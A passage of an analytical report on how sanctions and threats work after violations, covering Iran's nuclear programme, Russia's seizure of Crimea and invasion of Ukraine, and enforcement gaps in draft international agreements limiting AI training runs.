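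Later that month Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including that Iran stop all enrichment, curb its missile programme, end its support for groups such as Hezbollah and withdraw its forces from Syria. In return he offered to end all sanctions and restore diplomatic relations. As in South Africa, bundling the demands meant that Iran could expect little relief for a nuclear concession alone. The demands also came from the government that had just withdrawn the relief given for Iran's previous nuclear concession.

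Iran did not respond at once. President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would keep to the agreement as long as it received the economic benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* (2018). The European governments tried to preserve those benefits but couldn't persuade their companies to risk American penalties. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to less than a fifth of that by late 2019.

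After a year of this, Iran began to exceed the limits in announced steps, which IAEA inspectors verified:

- In July 2019 it passed 300 kg of enriched uranium and began enriching above 3.67%.
- In January 2021 it resumed enriching to 20%.
- In April 2021 it began enriching to 60%.
- By mid-June 2025 it had 440.9 kg at 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Besides sanctions, two attacks that Iran blamed on Israel contributed to the increases in enrichment. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and Iran moved to 60% days after an explosion at its main enrichment plant.

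Iran's gradual steps look like an attempt to compel the United States to restore sanctions relief, since Iran could at first have reversed each one quickly. The steps became harder to reverse as Iranian engineers learned to run more advanced centrifuges. By 2024 American officials put breakout time at a week or two. Talks with the Biden administration in 2021 and 2022 failed to restore the agreement. One obstacle was that Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, and Biden could not bind his successors.

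### The strikes and the return of UN sanctions

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give Iran more time, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and bombed three nuclear sites.

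The strikes heavily damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran then shut inspectors out of them. The IAEA had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes, but afterwards it could not say where the uranium enriched to 60% was.

Britain, France and Germany started snapback that August, with less than two months left before the procedure expired. They offered to postpone it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the relief on 19 September. That was five votes short, so the measure failed without a veto. UN sanctions returned on 27 September.

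Snapback restored UN sanctions as its designers intended, but the threat of it had not secured the concessions the Europeans wanted. The United States was already sanctioning Iran's oil and banks, so the UN measures added little economic pressure. They also revived the old resolutions' demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, which ended the 2015 compromise on that issue. A subsequent IAEA board resolution repeated the demand, according to the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune.

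### The bargain of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil had passed before the war. Oil reached $125 a barrel in late April. A ceasefire took hold that month, but the United States also began a naval blockade of Iranian ports, so each side was using economic pressure to make the other lift its own.

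In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum, which *US releases official agreement with Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem) reproduces in full. The United States would immediately begin to remove the blockade, permit Iranian oil exports and release frozen funds, while Iran restored passage through the strait. Iran would also leave its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions. A final deal, due within 60 days, would settle the future of enrichment and end all sanctions on an agreed schedule. It would require Iran, at minimum, to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision.

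The nuclear part was an interim freeze, as in 2013. Inspectors knew then what Iran was freezing, but in 2026 nobody outside Iran could verify it. Vice President JD Vance said on 22 June that Iran would let inspectors return, and the United States suspended its oil sanctions on Iran the same day, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US temporarily suspends Iran oil sanctions as nuclear inspectors return*.

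The oil relief lasted about two weeks. On 7 July the United States revoked it after accusing Iran of attacking three tankers. CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* quotes an American official who called the memorandum "entirely performance-based", while Iran's deputy foreign minister called the revocation a breach. American forces also struck targets in Iran. Because the accusation concerned shipping, Iran would have lost the relief even if it had kept every nuclear commitment.

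In September, negotiators discussed a smaller exchange in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would end the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). They did not agree on it. On 9 September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered further penalties there unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

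By mid-November inspectors still could not verify the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg at lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 2015 cap, which applied to uranium in gas form, allowed about 200 kg of uranium itself, so the unverified stock was about 45 times the old limit. Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume under the threat of American attack. The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted guarantees before going further and ruled out sending the uranium abroad.

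On 1 December Trump said he no longer wanted any peace agreement with Iran and would continue the blockade for as long as necessary, according to *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* in the Russian magazine Эксперт. Qatar was still trying to revive the talks. If Iran believes Trump, the blockade gives it no reason to make a nuclear concession, though it may still limit what Iran can afford to build. In November Secretary of State Marco Rubio similarly said that a lack of money or equipment could keep Iran from a bomb, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

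### Did sanctions compel the 2015 rollback?

Supporters of sanctions credit them with the 2015 agreement. David Cohen, who oversaw American financial sanctions under Obama, writes in a foreword to Rosenberg and Tama's paper that Iran negotiated once it was cut off from the financial system and could not collect its oil income. Cohen had helped design the policy and so had an interest in its success, but the timing supports him. Oil and banking sanctions tightened sharply in 2011 and 2012, Iranians elected Rouhani in June 2013 after he promised to seek relief, and the interim deal followed within months.

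On the other reading, the agreement became possible because the United States stopped demanding that Iran give up enrichment. The Security Council had made that demand since 2006, and Iran had responded by installing thousands more centrifuges. In 2005, before any UN sanctions, Iran had offered European governments to accept limits and inspections if it could keep some enrichment, but they turned the offer down.

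That history shows that Iran was interested in a compromise before the sanctions, but not that it would have accepted the same limits without them. By 2013 it had spent years and large sums on its centrifuges, and it had little reason to remove two-thirds of them without getting something in return. The agreement probably required both the sanctions, which gave the United States something to trade, and the concession on enrichment, which reduced what Iran had to give up enough for sanctions relief to make up for it.

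After 2018 the United States restored severe sanctions but went back to demanding no enrichment, and Iran expanded its programme. This favours the second reading but is not conclusive, because the withdrawal had also made Iran distrust American promises. Iran might have refused even the 2015 terms without a better guarantee, and its demand for one in 2021 and 2022 suggests that this distrust mattered. It is also impossible to know whether the original agreement would have survived the expiry of its limits in 2026.

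### Making relief harder to take back

If Congress repealed sanctions laws in return for concessions, a later president could not restore the sanctions simply by ending a waiver. Congress never did this for Iran, and majorities in both houses opposed the 2015 agreement, although they lacked the votes to block it. Even after repeal, a president could impose new sanctions under emergency powers. Rosenberg and Tama suggest that sanctions laws should expire after a set number of years unless Congress renews them, which would make eventual relief the default. Miller suggests consulting Congress earlier so that more members have a stake in the deal. The 2026 memorandum relied instead on a binding Security Council resolution to endorse the final deal. The Council had also endorsed the 2015 agreement but could not keep the United States in it.

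In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money and releases it when the target meets a stated condition. This protects the target only if the sender cannot stop the payment. In September 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move from South Korea to Qatar, for humanitarian purchases, as part of a prisoner exchange. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, American and Qatari officials agreed to withhold it. The 2026 arrangement was no safer for Iran, because when the United States revoked the oil waiver, it directed the proceeds of sales already under way into a blocked account. A stronger escrow would need a neutral bank and a release condition that neither side controls, such as an IAEA report.

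Trading in stages limits what the target can lose to a dishonest sender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran would lose 10 by accepting a set of limits and gain 12 from full relief, a net gain of 2 if the sender delivers. Iran sees a 30% chance that the sender will deliver nothing. In a single exchange, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so it refuses. If the two sides trade in five equal steps and Iran stops at the first broken promise, it risks only 2 and can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

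Under the interim deal of 2013, Iran received money in instalments as inspectors confirmed each step. Such staging protects the sanctioned state less when the other side keeps its early promises and breaks a later one. Iran had made its largest concessions long before the United States withdrew in 2018.

**Guarantees to firms.** Miller suggests government export credits and guarantees, along with clearer legal advice on what business is allowed. In the factory example, a government could promise to repay the company 50 if sanctions returned within the ten years. Sanctions have about an 89% chance of returning in that time, so the promise is worth about 45 and raises the expected return from 89 to 134. The company would then invest. If the government that lifted the sanctions gave the guarantee, it would have to pay whenever it restored them, which would give it a reason to keep its word.

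The United States never offered such a guarantee for investment in Iran. After the American withdrawal, European governments tried to protect their companies by forbidding them to obey the renewed sanctions, and in 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade without dollars. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. Most large European companies had more business to lose in the United States than in Iran, and no European government offered to compensate them for lost American business.

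## Russia in Crimea and Ukraine: sanctions after territory has been taken

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of the country in February 2022. Other governments had almost no time to threaten sanctions before Russia seized Crimea. They had about three months before the invasion, but Russia still went ahead. It has since withdrawn from some Ukrainian land because of military pressure, not sanctions.

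### How a fait accompli works

The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) recounts how the political scientist Dan Altman uses a robbery to distinguish brute force, coercion and the fait accompli. A robber can kill a man and take his wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot him unless he hands it over (coercion), or snatch it and count on him not to give chase (fait accompli).

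A state that seizes territory has to judge how much it can take before the victim fights back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting to retake any part of a border region would do a state 30 units of harm. The state would accept the loss of land it values at 20, but would fight to recover land it values at 50. A neighbour does best by seizing land the state values at slightly less than 30, but it has to guess that limit. Argentina guessed wrong in 1982, when it seized the Falkland Islands and Britain fought to recover them.

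Speed matters because keeping soldiers out is usually easier than driving them out. If the state could have blocked the seizure with losses of 10 but needed a week to move its troops, a neighbour that finishes in two days raises the losses from resisting to 30. A training run that ends before other governments notice it would have a similar advantage. The state may still fight over land worth 20 if it expects the neighbour to come back for more, because it then has more than 20 at stake.

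Altman counts 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to give up territory. Since 1945, there have been 82 such seizures and 2 such threats. The 112 seizures include 28 immediate attempts by the victim to retake the land, which Altman codes separately, so there were 84 distinct cases. He leaves out conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

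These totals show which method states have used to gain land, but not how often each method works, because they omit threats that failed and seizures that a warning prevented. They also don't show how often the taker kept the land, because a seizure counts even if the taker later loses it. Victims hit back at once in a third of the distinct cases. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to a description from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, it finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued.

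A warning that would deter an invasion may not deter a small seizure of land. In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman argues that even a clearly declared policy is often not enough. He prefers tripwires, small forces stationed where an attacker would have to fight them, as in West Berlin during the Cold War. Sanctions don't follow a seizure automatically unless a law requires them. Otherwise, governments have to decide on them afterward, when the land may look too small to justify the cost.

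### Crimea in 2014

On 27 February 2014, armed men in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea's parliament. Russia at first denied they were its soldiers. The new authorities held a referendum on 16 March, and President Vladimir Putin signed a treaty of annexation on 18 March, 19 days after the seizure began. Ukraine had a new government, and its troops on the peninsula put up almost no armed resistance.

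On 6 March the United States created the legal basis for sanctions, and European Union leaders threatened travel bans and asset freezes. Both imposed their first measures on Russian officials on 17 March, the day before the annexation treaty. The threat was compellent from the start because Russian forces already controlled the peninsula. But the European leaders also made a deterrent threat, warning of much wider economic measures if Russia destabilised Ukraine further. The EU eventually had separate sanctions for different purposes.

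| EU measures | First imposed | What the EU wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Travel bans and asset freezes on individuals | March 2014 | Russian troops back in their bases, and talks with Ukraine |
| Restrictions on trade with Crimea | June 2014 | An end to the annexation |
| Limits on state banks, oil equipment and arms sales | July 2014 | An end to Russian support for the separatists in eastern Ukraine |

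The July measures followed the downing of a Malaysian airliner, which killed 298 people, over territory held by Russian-backed separatists. The measures shut Russian state-owned banks out of European capital markets but left the trade in Russian oil and gas alone, as Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran point out in an article for the London Defence Conference.

Supporters can argue that the sanctions limited Russia's advance. In April 2014 Putin referred to a broad stretch of southern and eastern Ukraine as Novorossiya, or New Russia, but by early 2015 Russian-backed forces held parts of only two provinces there, and the front barely moved until 2022.

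Russia sent regular troops into eastern Ukraine in August 2014, weeks after the toughest sanctions began, which weakens the argument that sanctions kept it from advancing further. Ukrainian resistance and weak local support for the separatists elsewhere would have made a further advance difficult anyway. The fear of more sanctions may have been an additional deterrent, but nobody can say how strong it was.

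The claim that sanctions could make Russia return Crimea is much weaker. Russia had declared the peninsula part of its own territory and had a major naval base there, so withdrawal would have been a public surrender. Russia also had little to gain from withdrawing. In March 2015 EU leaders tied relief from the July measures to the Minsk agreements, two ceasefire deals that covered eastern Ukraine but not Crimea. Russia could therefore have escaped the heaviest sanctions while keeping Crimea, and handing it back would not by itself have ended them. The restrictions on trade with the peninsula were tied to its return, but they hurt Crimea's small economy far more than Russia's. They served mainly as norm signalling, by showing that the EU did not accept the annexation.

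### The warning of winter 2021–22

In late 2021 Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border, and the United States and Britain organised a threat of sanctions to prevent an invasion. On 1 December Secretary of State Antony Blinken promised "high-impact economic measures that we have refrained from pursuing in the past". Officials repeated the warning in public and in private. The press reported that governments were considering cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, and banning exports of technology and even consumer goods to Russia.

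Bowen and Moran give several reasons why the threat failed:

- It was vague, especially about oil and gas, which many European countries bought from Russia.
- The mild response of 2014 may have convinced Putin that he could withstand whatever came next.
- Russia had spent the years since then building up its foreign currency reserves and reducing its dependence on foreign investment.
- The United States and others had ruled out fighting for Ukraine.
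- Putin may have wanted control of Ukraine so much that no threat of sanctions would have stopped him.

The Russian government underestimated the response. In January 2022 the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, called possible sanctions on banks "unpleasant" but "do-able". Bowen and Moran note that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later admitted that the scale of the sanctions had surprised Moscow. Russia had also left about €300 billion of its reserves where other governments could freeze them, and it would probably have moved much of that money beforehand if it had expected a freeze.

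A specific threat can give the target time to prepare. If the senders had announced that they would freeze Russia's reserves, the threat might have been a stronger deterrent, but Russia would have had months to move the money. They kept the sanction effective by staying silent, but a sanction that the target doesn't expect cannot deter it. Senders can avoid this choice by threatening measures that the target can't quickly prepare for, such as refusing to buy its gas, but in 2022 those measures would have cost Europe the most.

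A clearer threat might still have failed. Hovi and his co-authors argued that imposed sanctions can work when a target discovers that it has underestimated them. Russia underestimated the sanctions but kept fighting after they were imposed. Either Putin wanted Ukraine enough that he would have invaded even if he had foreseen the full sanctions, or retreat had become harder once the war was under way and Russian soldiers were dying. If the second explanation is right, the same sanctions might have prevented the invasion had Putin believed they would be imposed, even though they could not reverse it.

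### From reversing the invasion to weakening the army

Governments that sanctioned Russia after February 2022 wanted to punish it and make it change course, but also to reduce its export income and deny its army technology. Reddie and Walker (2025), in *Between Power and Promise*, judge that the measures badly hurt some sectors, such as aviation and artificial intelligence, but did not decisively change Moscow's calculations.

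Russia's official figures show that its economy shrank by little more than 1% in 2022 and then grew by around 4% in each of the next two years. Military spending drove much of that growth, and weapons production counts toward national output even though it doesn't make people richer. By October 2026 the economy was struggling but did not look close to collapse, according to Mondaq's *The Trump Administration Considers Sanctions Relief For Russia*. The government was paying more to service its debt, raising taxes and cutting spending on health and education. The war would have strained the budget even without sanctions, so these difficulties do not measure the sanctions' effect.

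As the chance of forcing Russia to withdraw faded, limiting its army became the more realistic aim, because it can succeed in part. If Russia pays twice as much for a smuggled machine tool, it can afford fewer of them. But governments with this aim have a reason to keep the sanctions even after a ceasefire.

The sanctions were far from fully constraining Russia, mainly because large economies did not join them. Bowen and Moran report that China and India came to buy about 90% of Russia's oil exports, and that Russian imports of Chinese machine tools rose tenfold. Russia was also importing about $900 million a month in battlefield and dual-use (civilian and military) technology.

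The countries imposing sanctions had reasons to leave gaps in them. Russia sells so much oil that removing it from the market would raise prices everywhere. The G7, a group of rich democracies, therefore capped the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market. Russia assembled a network of shippers to get around the cap.

In September 2026 President Trump signed a law aimed at the countries that had not joined the sanctions. It called for 100% tariffs on all goods from the five largest buyers of Russian crude oil. He waived them on 16 October, two days before the deadline. Fuel prices at home limited how much pressure he was willing to apply. Diaz reports in *Trump waives Russia energy tariffs and sanctions under Graham law* that the measures conflicted with his effort to lower record diesel prices before the November elections. A week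 before the waiver, he had eased sanctions on Russian diesel, according to CBS News' *Trump waives tariffs on largest buyers of Russian oil*. The waiver also avoided a clash with China, India and Turkey.

### The frozen reserves

EU countries blocked about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. Most of these assets are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. Estimates of Euroclear's share in late 2026 range from €185 billion to €204 billion.

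Europe could promise to return Russia's frozen assets to give Russia a reason to settle, or spend them on compensation for Ukraine, but it cannot return money it has spent. In December 2025 EU leaders failed to agree on a plan to use the assets, mainly because Belgium feared the legal and financial risks, and borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead. The EU has used the interest on the assets, about €8 billion so far, to help repay an earlier loan.

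Stefano Grassi, a European Commission official, said in November 2026 that Russia's frozen assets would stay frozen until it ended the war, paid compensation and stopped creating such threats, according to Fakti's *Euroclear: Russian assets affect confidence in the EU*. A ceasefire would therefore not be enough. Compensation could absorb the whole sum, since rebuilding Ukraine is estimated to cost almost three times Euroclear's Russian holdings, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*. Russia has little reason to make concessions for money it doesn't expect to recover.

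Holding the assets also costs the senders money. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages. The company went to court in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). In October 2026 Euroclear said Russian countermeasures had cost it €233 million, about two-thirds of it in legal fees. It also warned that seizing the assets could frighten other investors away from Europe.

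### Relief in the peace talks

The United States began offering relief before Russia made any concession on territory. Trump imposed sanctions on the oil companies Lukoil and Rosneft in October 2025 to push Putin towards a settlement. In December, two days after his envoys met Putin in Moscow, he suspended the sanctions on Lukoil's filling stations outside Russia. Vanguard's *Trump envoys press plan with Ukraine as sanctions eased on Russia* (2025) observes that Putin showed no public sign of changing his position. A first draft of the American peace plan would have required Ukraine to surrender land that Russia had failed to capture.

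The sanctions relief of October 2026 followed the same pattern. Trump defended it on 18 October, writing that he did not want to drive Russia from the negotiating table. But a target that gets relief while it is still fighting has less reason to stop. Senators from both parties made a version of this argument when they urged him to enforce the new law and strengthen his bargaining position.

Later that month the United States proposed a demilitarised zone across the Donbas, the eastern region that includes Donetsk, along with extensive sanctions relief, according to an Economist report summarised in NV's *Witkoff peace blueprint trades Ukrainian territory and NATO bid for Nord Stream* (2026). Talks among the United States, Russia and Ukraine opened in Abu Dhabi on 10 November. UNIAN's *Trump's Special Representative Revealed Details of Negotiations to End the War* says Washington was considering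 gradual sanctions relief that it could withdraw if Russia broke the agreement.

The American government could promise only part of what Russia wanted, because the EU held most of the frozen reserves, controlled access to its markets and showed no sign of easing its sanctions. American relief based on waivers would also be unstable, as Mondaq notes and as Iran had already found.

The Irish Times' *Donald Trump shelves plans for business deals with Russia* (2026) reported on 25 November that Putin had turned down energy and aviation ventures that the United States had offered as an incentive to end the war. Trump's envoys told European officials that they had dropped the idea, according to Financial Times sources cited in Meduza's *Trump administration abandons business deals as incentive for Russia* (2026). Firmer guarantees might have helped if Putin doubted that the ventures would outlast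 Trump, but not if he wanted land more than business.

By 2 December the talks had produced no breakthrough and no date for another round. Fakti's *Witkoff: All sides must make difficult decisions* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they "have not been productive". By then the territorial dispute was about where Russia would stop. Ukraine accepted a ceasefire along the existing front as a basis for negotiation, while Russia demanded all of Donetsk, including the part Ukraine still held.

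## Draft AI agreements: what they provide for after a violation

No agreement in force between states limits the size of AI training runs. A government that trained a very large model today might alarm its rivals, but it would not break any promise to them.

The United States and China have only reached the stage of talks. In September 2026 they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the government texts quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

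Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel would probably cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. A training run that goes as planned, however large, is not such an incident. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship can support.

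Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Trump said the next day that the two countries would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not describe them or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor even the military understanding.

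### A draft built to prevent

The fullest text setting out the terms of an actual limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that it must not be built even once, so most of the draft covers what governments would do before a training run.

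A government planning a training run between the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴ would have to report its plans in advance, hand over the training code, give access to the data and estimate the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China would be present at the site, and the run could go ahead only if both approved it in writing. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

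The draft would normally bar members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to governments outside the agreement. Miller credits penalties known in advance with deterring nuclear programmes, and this restriction is the closest the draft comes to one. A member that broke the rules would face no penalty as automatic as the Glenn Amendment's sanctions for a nuclear test.

Other clauses apply once training has begun. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, could order a pause if a monitored model showed worrying abilities. If the body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, their owner would have to switch them off. The table sorts the main provisions by what they could achieve.

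| Provision | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article IV | Limits on training, with advance approval of medium-sized runs | Prevents a run |
| Articles V and VI | Declared data centres and controls on chip sales | Prevents a run |
| Article IV | Orders to pause or halt | Stops a run under way |
| Article VII | Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify | Stops a run under way |
| Article XI | More monitoring and restrictions | Prevents the next run |
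| Article XI | Surrender of hardware | Partly reverses a violation by removing the chips |
| Article XI | A call for sanctions | Depends on what the sanctioning states demand |
| Article XII | Sabotage, seizure or destruction of chips | Prevents or stops a run |

### A duty to halt but not to delete

Under Article IV, a government that discovers a forbidden run in its territory must report it and halt it "if it is ongoing". If the run has finished, the government only has to report it. Articles I to XII neither require anyone to delete the finished model's weights nor set out a procedure for doing so. The draft does have a procedure for destroying chips, which inspectors would supervise and record in a certificate.

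The agreement's governing body, the Executive Council, could still demand deletion, because the remedies in Article XI are only examples and the Council could add others. Article XII mentions the surrender or destruction of "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), which might include model weights, but only as one of the conditions for ending an attack. Proving to others that it had deleted a model would be a separate problem for a government.

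Scher and his colleagues concentrate on training because "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained." Once a model could do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains.

One technical control discussed in the draft agreements is a limit on the speed of connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables that would allow a data centre to run models but not to train large ones. This would make a second forbidden training run much harder, but the government could still use the model it already had.

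The draft deliberately sets a low limit on training computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V3 each took several times the permitted amount to train, so a government that exceeded the limit by as much might well end up with a similar model. Other governments would then have plenty of time to respond, but the draft gives them little guidance on what to demand. If a forbidden run instead produced a superintelligence, sanctions would probably come too late to matter.

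Models trained at the limit could become more dangerous over time. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The draft would ban much of the research behind this trend, but a government willing to break the training limit might break the research ban too.

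The draft only partly freezes existing models. It prohibits further training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model, and requires the inspectors' approval for further training between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. A government could keep adjusting a forbidden model without approval if it used less than 10²² FLOP.

Surrendering hardware would limit a violating government more, because with fewer chips it could serve fewer users and would struggle to train a successor model. But those chips also run lawful AI services, so the government would lose more than it had gained from the violation, and making it comply would take heavier sanctions.

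### Sanctions before force

Article XII allows a member to take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The text published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on superintelligence, makes these a last resort. A member should first try steps such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may skip these steps in an emergency or when time is short, as it could be if a run were close to finishing.

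A member may use force only if there is credible evidence that someone is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. A forbidden training run easily meets this test, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits has that aim. The presumption does not clearly cover a finished model. If the model falls short of superintelligence, a government that only runs it is neither training a new system nor deploying a superintelligence. The government would come within Article XII only if it did something more, such as starting another forbidden run or using the model for banned research.

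The rules for ending protective actions assume an activity that can still be stopped. A member must cease when any one of three conditions is met:

- The inspectorate certifies that the activities have ceased.
- The target surrenders or destroys its chip clusters or other enabling assets, and inspectors verify this.
- The acting state decides that the threat has abated.

Read literally, the first condition could be met when a forbidden run finishes, because the training has ceased. The inspectorate might argue that the model is still a threat and refuse to certify this. Another clause in the article supports that position, since it provides for any action to end when the threat is gone. A final text would need to settle which reading applies.

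Article XII also requires the attacking state to publish the conditions under which it would stop and to commit to stopping once they are met. Iraq lacked this kind of assurance in the late 1990s. Articles XI and XII include no such commitment on sanctions, and they do not specify what a violator must do to have sanctions lifted or who would decide that it had done enough. A government facing an attack would therefore be told more clearly how to end it than a government facing sanctions would, although sanctions are meant to come first and make an attack unnecessary.

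The gap matters most after a completed training run, when a government needs to know whether it must hand over its chips, delete the model or accept more inspectors, and whether trade would resume if it did.

### When the violator sits on the Council

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The *International Agreement* requires consensus for all the Council's "proactive" decisions. Article XI makes no exception for deciding that a member has broken the agreement, and it does not bar an accused Council member from the decision. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself and any remedy that depends on that finding.

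The same problem arises earlier, when the other side is still looking for evidence. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council agrees, the host must give access within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. The inspected country must also accept the inspectors.

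A monitored run cannot lawfully go ahead if the American and Chinese inspectors disagree, so the need for agreement favours restraint before a run starts. After a forbidden run, it favours the violator, because there is no finding and no collective penalty if the two governments disagree.

The snapback procedure in the 2015 Iran agreement prevented a veto from blocking penalties. UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and an accuser with a veto could block that vote. An AI agreement could similarly impose set penalties after a formal complaint unless both countries on its Council agreed to drop them. But either country could then penalise the other by making a false accusation, which might make both unwilling to sign.

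Smaller states would have less protection. Scher and his colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring other countries in or suppress their projects, with sanctions if necessary. That is plausible when both want to act. But if the violator is a close partner of either the United States or China, that country can block a finding of violation, much as Russia's veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

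The Council can also expand, and each new member would have a veto. If each member independently supported a justified finding 80% of the time (an invented figure), a Council of two would agree in 64% of cases and a Council of five in 33%. A larger Council might impose heavier sanctions, since more economies would take part, but it would be less likely to impose them.

If the violator is the United States or China, the draft leaves the response mainly to the other. Each would run its own verification through its intelligence services, and the inspectorate would have to share everything it learned with both. Article XII would let either use force without the Council's permission. Other members would promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or retaliate for it. It is hard to believe that a nuclear-armed state would keep this promise after an attack on its data centres.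 The Council would review the action afterwards, but if the consensus rule also applied to that review, the attacker could block any criticism.

An appeal to the UN Security Council would fail too, because both countries also have a veto there. The remaining option is for one country to impose sanctions on the other, alone or with its allies. Members could do this without a formal finding, but other governments would have to decide for themselves whom to believe, and many would have strong commercial reasons not to join.

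The United States has also already imposed part of the penalty that would best suit a forbidden training run. On 16 November 2026 it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. The most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying that China had ordered few. KJZZ reports that Trump said he could accept selling China no chips at all, though he noted that China would then make its own.

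Because the restrictions are already in force, China, like Pakistan before its 1998 tests, has less to lose from a new threat. The United States could offer to relax them in return for a limit on training. China would then have a supply to lose if it broke the limit, but it would also be better able to break it.

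## Finishing a prohibited training run before others can respond

A threat of sanctions can stop a forbidden training run only while the run is still going. How long the run takes depends on its size and the number of chips the government uses. A run just over the limit in the draft agreement could finish in less than three days.

### How long a run takes

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so we assume it uses half of this capacity. Ten thousand chips then perform 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. The table gives the times for other combinations.

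| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's limit) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | About 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 116 days |

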